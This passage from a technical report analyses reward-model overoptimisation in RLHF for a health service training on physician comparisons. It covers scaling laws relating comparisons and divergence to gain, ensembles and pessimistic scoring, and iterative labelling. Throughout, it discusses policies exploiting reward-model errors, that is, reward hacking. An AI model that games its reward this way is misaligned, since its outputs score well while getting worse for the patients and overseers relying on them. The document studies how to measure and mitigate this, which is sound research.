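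Under the normal-noise assumptions, a reward model with 75% accuracy should pick a better draft from 64 than from 16 in about 70% of those pairs. Because physicians make errors, they would prefer the draft from 64 about 62% of the time. With 300 judgements, the 95% interval is about ±6 points. If physicians clearly prefer the top-scoring draft from the first 16, the reward model is already overoptimised at 64 drafts, and a long PPO run would be risky. Frick and colleagues saw this on a coding test, where many reward models chose worse answers as the number of responses grew. They used up to 32 responses, which they note moves the policy about as far as PPO training does.

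Measuring score spread requires no labels. The service can have its policy write 16 drafts for each question, put the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and calculate the variance of each model's scores within each question. Low variance is a warning sign for PPO if physicians see clear differences among the same drafts. High variance is useful only if the reward model is also accurate on those drafts.

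If the spread is too low, training on comparisons between the policy's own drafts may raise it. When Razin and colleagues took three quarters of the training pairs from the policy instead of none, the reward variance rose from 0.31 to 0.62 and accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 58.7% to 65.6%. Accuracy on other models' responses fell only from 76.2% to 73.2%, whereas training entirely on the policy's pairs lowered it to 63.0%. The health service could therefore have its physicians spend most of their time comparing its own policy's drafts, while keeping some pairs from other models.

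## How much policy improvement can a given number of comparisons support?

The best current evidence suggests that the gain from optimising against a reward model grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons might increase the gain by about 15%. The evidence comes from general prompts and simulated judges, so it is better for estimating orders of magnitude than for setting an exact number.

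### The rise and fall of gold reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons, which a larger gold reward model labelled without error.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − βd)

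PPO: gold reward = d × (α − β log d).

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, which is four times the divergence, the gain has fallen to zero. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

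Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. But α and β followed no clean pattern as the amount of data changed, so the formulas can't be used to predict the gain from a given number of comparisons.

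### The threshold of 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues also reported that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, so the models needed more data rather than more training time.

The figure of 2,000 is not an established minimum for every project. The reward models were small members of the GPT-3 family, and the prompts covered many kinds of task. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models did not pass the threshold with much less data. This result contradicted other internal findings, and they warn that it may be an artefact of their set-up.

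Later experiments got useful results from less data. In the *ResponseRank* experiments, 580 pairs were enough for about 72% accuracy on human preferences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trained a reward model with only 70 million parameters on 1,000 comparisons, and optimising a policy against it with PPO raised the gold reward before overoptimisation set in.

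### A law for data and divergence together

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula that includes both the number of comparisons, M, and the divergence budget, K. The achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(min{log M, K}).

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so a looser divergence budget doesn't help a service that has few comparisons, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help when the budget is tight.

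The theory behind the formula imagines a large set of possible responses. Each has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The team chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards. The starting policy picks a relevant response without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average, and the gain is whatever a trained policy earns above that. Aouad and colleagues prove that

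gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two halves, one for each limit.

**The divergence limit.** A standard inequality relates averages under two policies. For any quantity f,

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the old policy).

1. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The left side is then t × gain.
2. Under the old policy, rewards follow the normal curve, so the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2.
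3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, and the bound becomes σ√(2K).

A budget of 2 therefore allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and a budget of 8 allows at most 4. Excellent responses are rare under the old policy, so making them common requires a large divergence from that policy.

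**The data limit.** This half gives the policy every advantage and asks how well it could still do.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. Suppose someone revealed the exact rewards of all the compared responses. The best the policy could do is pick the best relevant one. Call its advantage over μ Z, and let Z be zero if no compared response is both relevant and better than average.
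3. On average, at most 2pM compared responses are relevant. The quantity e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − μ)) over those responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms gives average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This has the same form as the bound in the first half, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

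The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 10 is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, so 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 responses. When both K and the effective amount of data are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The same growth rate holds when labels are noisy, though a policy may need more comparisons to approach it.

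### Testing the law

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. A fixed policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team applied best-of-N with many values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each Qwen3 model.

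They then fitted curves of the form

peak gain = a + b × f(M)

to ten reward models in each setting, with M running from 600 to 300,000. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain (an R² of 0.992). The figure was 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Across all sizes, label types and optimisation methods, the R² of √(log M) ranged from about 0.95 to 0.99.

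The experiment gives good evidence that gains grow roughly with the logarithm of the data, but only modest evidence for √(log M) over plain log M. With noiseless labels, log M had an R² of 0.990 for the smallest models. With noisy labels, it fit slightly better than √(log M), with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, √(log M) fit slightly better when labels were noiseless. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M. If they meet at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

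### What ten times as many comparisons would buy

The table shows how √(log M) grows, with the cost of physicians' labels at $2 to $18 each.

| Comparisons | √(log M) | Increase over 1,000 comparisons | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | – | $2,000–$18,000 |
| 2,000 | 2.76 | 5% | $4,000–$36,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% | $20,000–$180,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 29% | $200,000–$1.8 million |

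Doubling the term from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons, because log M has to quadruple.

These percentages apply to the gain itself only if the constant a in the fitted curve is zero. If a reward model trained on 100 comparisons gives no gain, the fitted curve is zero at M = 100, and going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the gain by 84%. In the theory, p can have a similar effect. If only 1% of compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the upper bound rises by 32% over the same range. A project near the bottom of its curve can therefore increase its gain by far more than 15% with its next tenfold increase in comparisons, which is another reason to run a pilot.

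### Setting the divergence budget from the data

If K is below the data limit, the policy misses some of the possible gain. If K is above it, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and the extra optimisation gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's errors. The budget should therefore grow with log M.

For best-of-N, the divergence is close to log N − 1 once N is above about 20. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about ten times as many drafts, since multiplying either number by ten adds 2.3 to its logarithm.

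The law doesn't determine how many drafts to start with, because that depends on p, which a project can't easily measure. With 1,000 comparisons, the theoretical limit on K is 7.6 (roughly 5,400 drafts) if every compared response is relevant to every prompt, and 3.0 (roughly 55 drafts) if 1% are. The health service would do better to find its starting point by experiment. If physicians stop seeing any improvement beyond 64 drafts with a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons, about 640 drafts would be a sensible first guess with 10,000 comparisons.

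A divergence budget from best-of-N can't be used for PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more divergence for the same amount of optimisation, since many of its changes to the policy have little to do with reward. In Wolf and colleagues' PPO runs, a policy trained against 1,000 comparisons collapsed only beyond a divergence of about 200, nearly 30 times log 1,000. A PPO project should have physicians compare several checkpoints from one run and stop training near the best one. With ten times as much data, the project could try a slightly larger budget, but not one ten times as large.

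The theory also leaves out overoptimisation. Optimising harder against a real reward model can lower the expected gold reward, but in the theory it never does, because the reward model's score for each response is the best possible estimate of its reward given the data.

### How far the law applies

The proof assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others, whereas real reward models generalise between responses. In the experiment, none of the test prompts had appeared in training. Applied literally, the theorem would predict zero gain, because none of the compared responses would be relevant to a test prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts. The theory is a good reason to try the formula, but the support for using it on real reward models comes from the experiment.

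The experiment's results at the smallest comparison counts are hard to interpret because every prompt supplied 300 pairs, so 600 comparisons covered just two prompts. A project with 600 physician labels would normally spread them over hundreds of questions, and its reward model would probably generalise better.

The number of training updates also grew with the data. The team trained for one pass in batches of 600, so the smallest reward model got one update and the largest got 500. A real project would use smaller batches and perhaps a second pass. The large batches and single pass probably made the small datasets look worse than they need to. If so, the true curve would be flatter.

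The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and about a third involved coding. A reward model produced all the labels. In the noisy condition, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, more than the 18% noise estimated for physicians. But those errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and physicians' errors probably don't.

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy either. Their second optimisation method, exponential tilting, gives each of the 8,192 existing responses a weight proportional to e^(β × score), where a larger β optimises harder. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, but it can't produce the new behaviours that PPO sometimes does. The team also chose the best N using the gold reward on the test prompts. A project would need extra physician labels to find that N, and would sometimes choose the wrong one.

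### What a narrow domain might change

In the theory, a narrow domain would have a larger p, because a judgement about one patient's question is more likely to be relevant to another's. The data limit depends on p × M, so making p ten times larger would have the same effect on the gain as collecting ten times as many comparisons, and could save a project a lot of money.

The spread in draft quality, σ, may matter more than the number of comparisons. The gain is proportional to σ, so a policy whose drafts vary 15% more in quality could gain as much as one with ten times the data. Before buying more labels, the health service could check whether a different prompt or sampling temperature produces more varied drafts without lowering their average quality.

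The quality of medical answers may also have a ceiling. A reply about warfarin and ibuprofen that is correct, clear and complete can't get much better, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four prompts, and all four distributions had longer tails on the bad side. If there is a ceiling, gains would level off sooner than the law predicts.

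The curve could also have a different shape. Suppose the physicians' standard depends on features that the network already represents, so the variance of the reward model's errors is proportional to 1/M. Suppose also that at 1,000 comparisons this variance equals the variance in quality, which corresponds to 75% accuracy. Under the normal-noise assumptions, increasing to 10,000 comparisons would then raise the best-of-N gain by 35% for any fixed N, and increasing to 100,000 would add only another 4%. The square-root-log rule predicts 15% and 12% for the same two steps. Nobody has tested which pattern a narrow domain follows, so large early gains may not continue.

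### Do ensembles and pessimism stretch a small dataset?

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. It needs more computing but no extra labels, which makes it attractive to a project that pays physicians. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

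- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores

The last two are forms of pessimism, because a draft scores well only if every model rates it highly. They work when the models make different mistakes.

Under best-of-N, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with 25% of labels flipped. Selecting by either of the two pessimistic scores caused no overoptimisation even at 12,500 responses, while selecting by the average score did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the pessimistic scores needed only a small divergence penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of its gain. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped beyond what more data achieved, and that four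 or five models were enough.

These large gains came at an extreme level of optimisation, where a single reward model does badly. Choosing among 16 drafts leaves much less overoptimisation to prevent.

Ensembles also can't remove mistakes that all their members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measures this with the same formula used for correlated test pairs. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of c, the judges are worth J / (1 + (J − 1) × c) independent ones. In one test, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

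Still, 1.5 is enough to cut the variance of the errors by a third. For a reward model with 75% accuracy, the normal-noise formula then gives a best-of-N gain about 10% larger. By the square-root-log rule, a project with 1,000 comparisons would need about 4,000 for the same increase. Reward models trained on the same physicians' labels may share more errors than the ones in this test, so the benefit could be smaller.

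Afrin and Shihab also measured how well ensembles chose among 32 answers to mathematics problems. An ensemble of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including taking the minimum and penalising disagreement, reliably beat the plain average. The policy was so weak that only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, which left little room for the methods to differ. Pessimistic scoring may also matter less when choosing among 32 responses than among 12,500.

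Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its reward models share. If every model scores a reassuring tone two points too highly, the variance penalty is zero. Only an outside check, such as having physicians judge the top-scoring drafts, would reveal the mistake. Instead of the ensemble's variance, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a separate estimate of how unusual a response is. This estimate is designed to be small for the policy's typical responses and large for strange ones. It could catch some errors that an ensemble shares, but it would also penalise good answers of a kind the data never covered.

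### Fresh labels on the policy's new outputs

A project can also label in rounds, with each round's pairs drawn from the latest policy. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers an equal distance in each of k rounds, the final gold reward rises by

β × d × log k.

The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so most of the benefit comes early.

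Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds in simulation, with 1,000 new comparisons in each. The gold reward improved each round, but for most methods the improvements diminished after the third. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training only on the newest 1,000 worked less well, but still much better than the first round, which also used 1,000. This suggests that newer pairs are more useful than pairs from the starting policy. The main experiments did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons collected at the start, so they don't show how much a project gains by collecting the same number over several rounds.

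Starting each round from the original policy was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had overoptimised. The formula assumes, however, that each round continues from the last. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger saving from fresh labels. Their algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, repeats these steps:

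1. Take 64 new prompts and have the current policy write 16 responses to each.
2. Score the responses with 100 small reward networks that share one language model, and find the pair on which their predicted preferences differ most.
3. Get a label for that pair.
4. Update the reward model and then the policy.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels collected from the starting policy. Fresh labels alone, on randomly chosen pairs, also beat ordinary RLHF. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse partway through training, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal.

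The result doesn't contradict the square-root-log law, whose proof assumes that the team chooses its pairs without any information about the rewards. But because the law's curve is so flat, a small improvement in the policy can look like a dramatic saving in labels. Going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the gain by only 11%, so any method that raises the gain by 11% at 20,000 comparisons is equivalent to a tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that prediction extrapolates far beyond their data.

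A simulated judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and also graded the final policies. It could answer immediately, whereas physicians using the algorithm would have to label about 310 successive batches to reach 20,000 comparisons, with retraining after each batch. The team's slower baseline collected 25,600 labels between updates, which is more than many medical projects will ever have. Three or four rounds of several hundred comparisons are more realistic for the health service, and the experiments by Wolf and colleagues are a closer guide to what those rounds might achieve.
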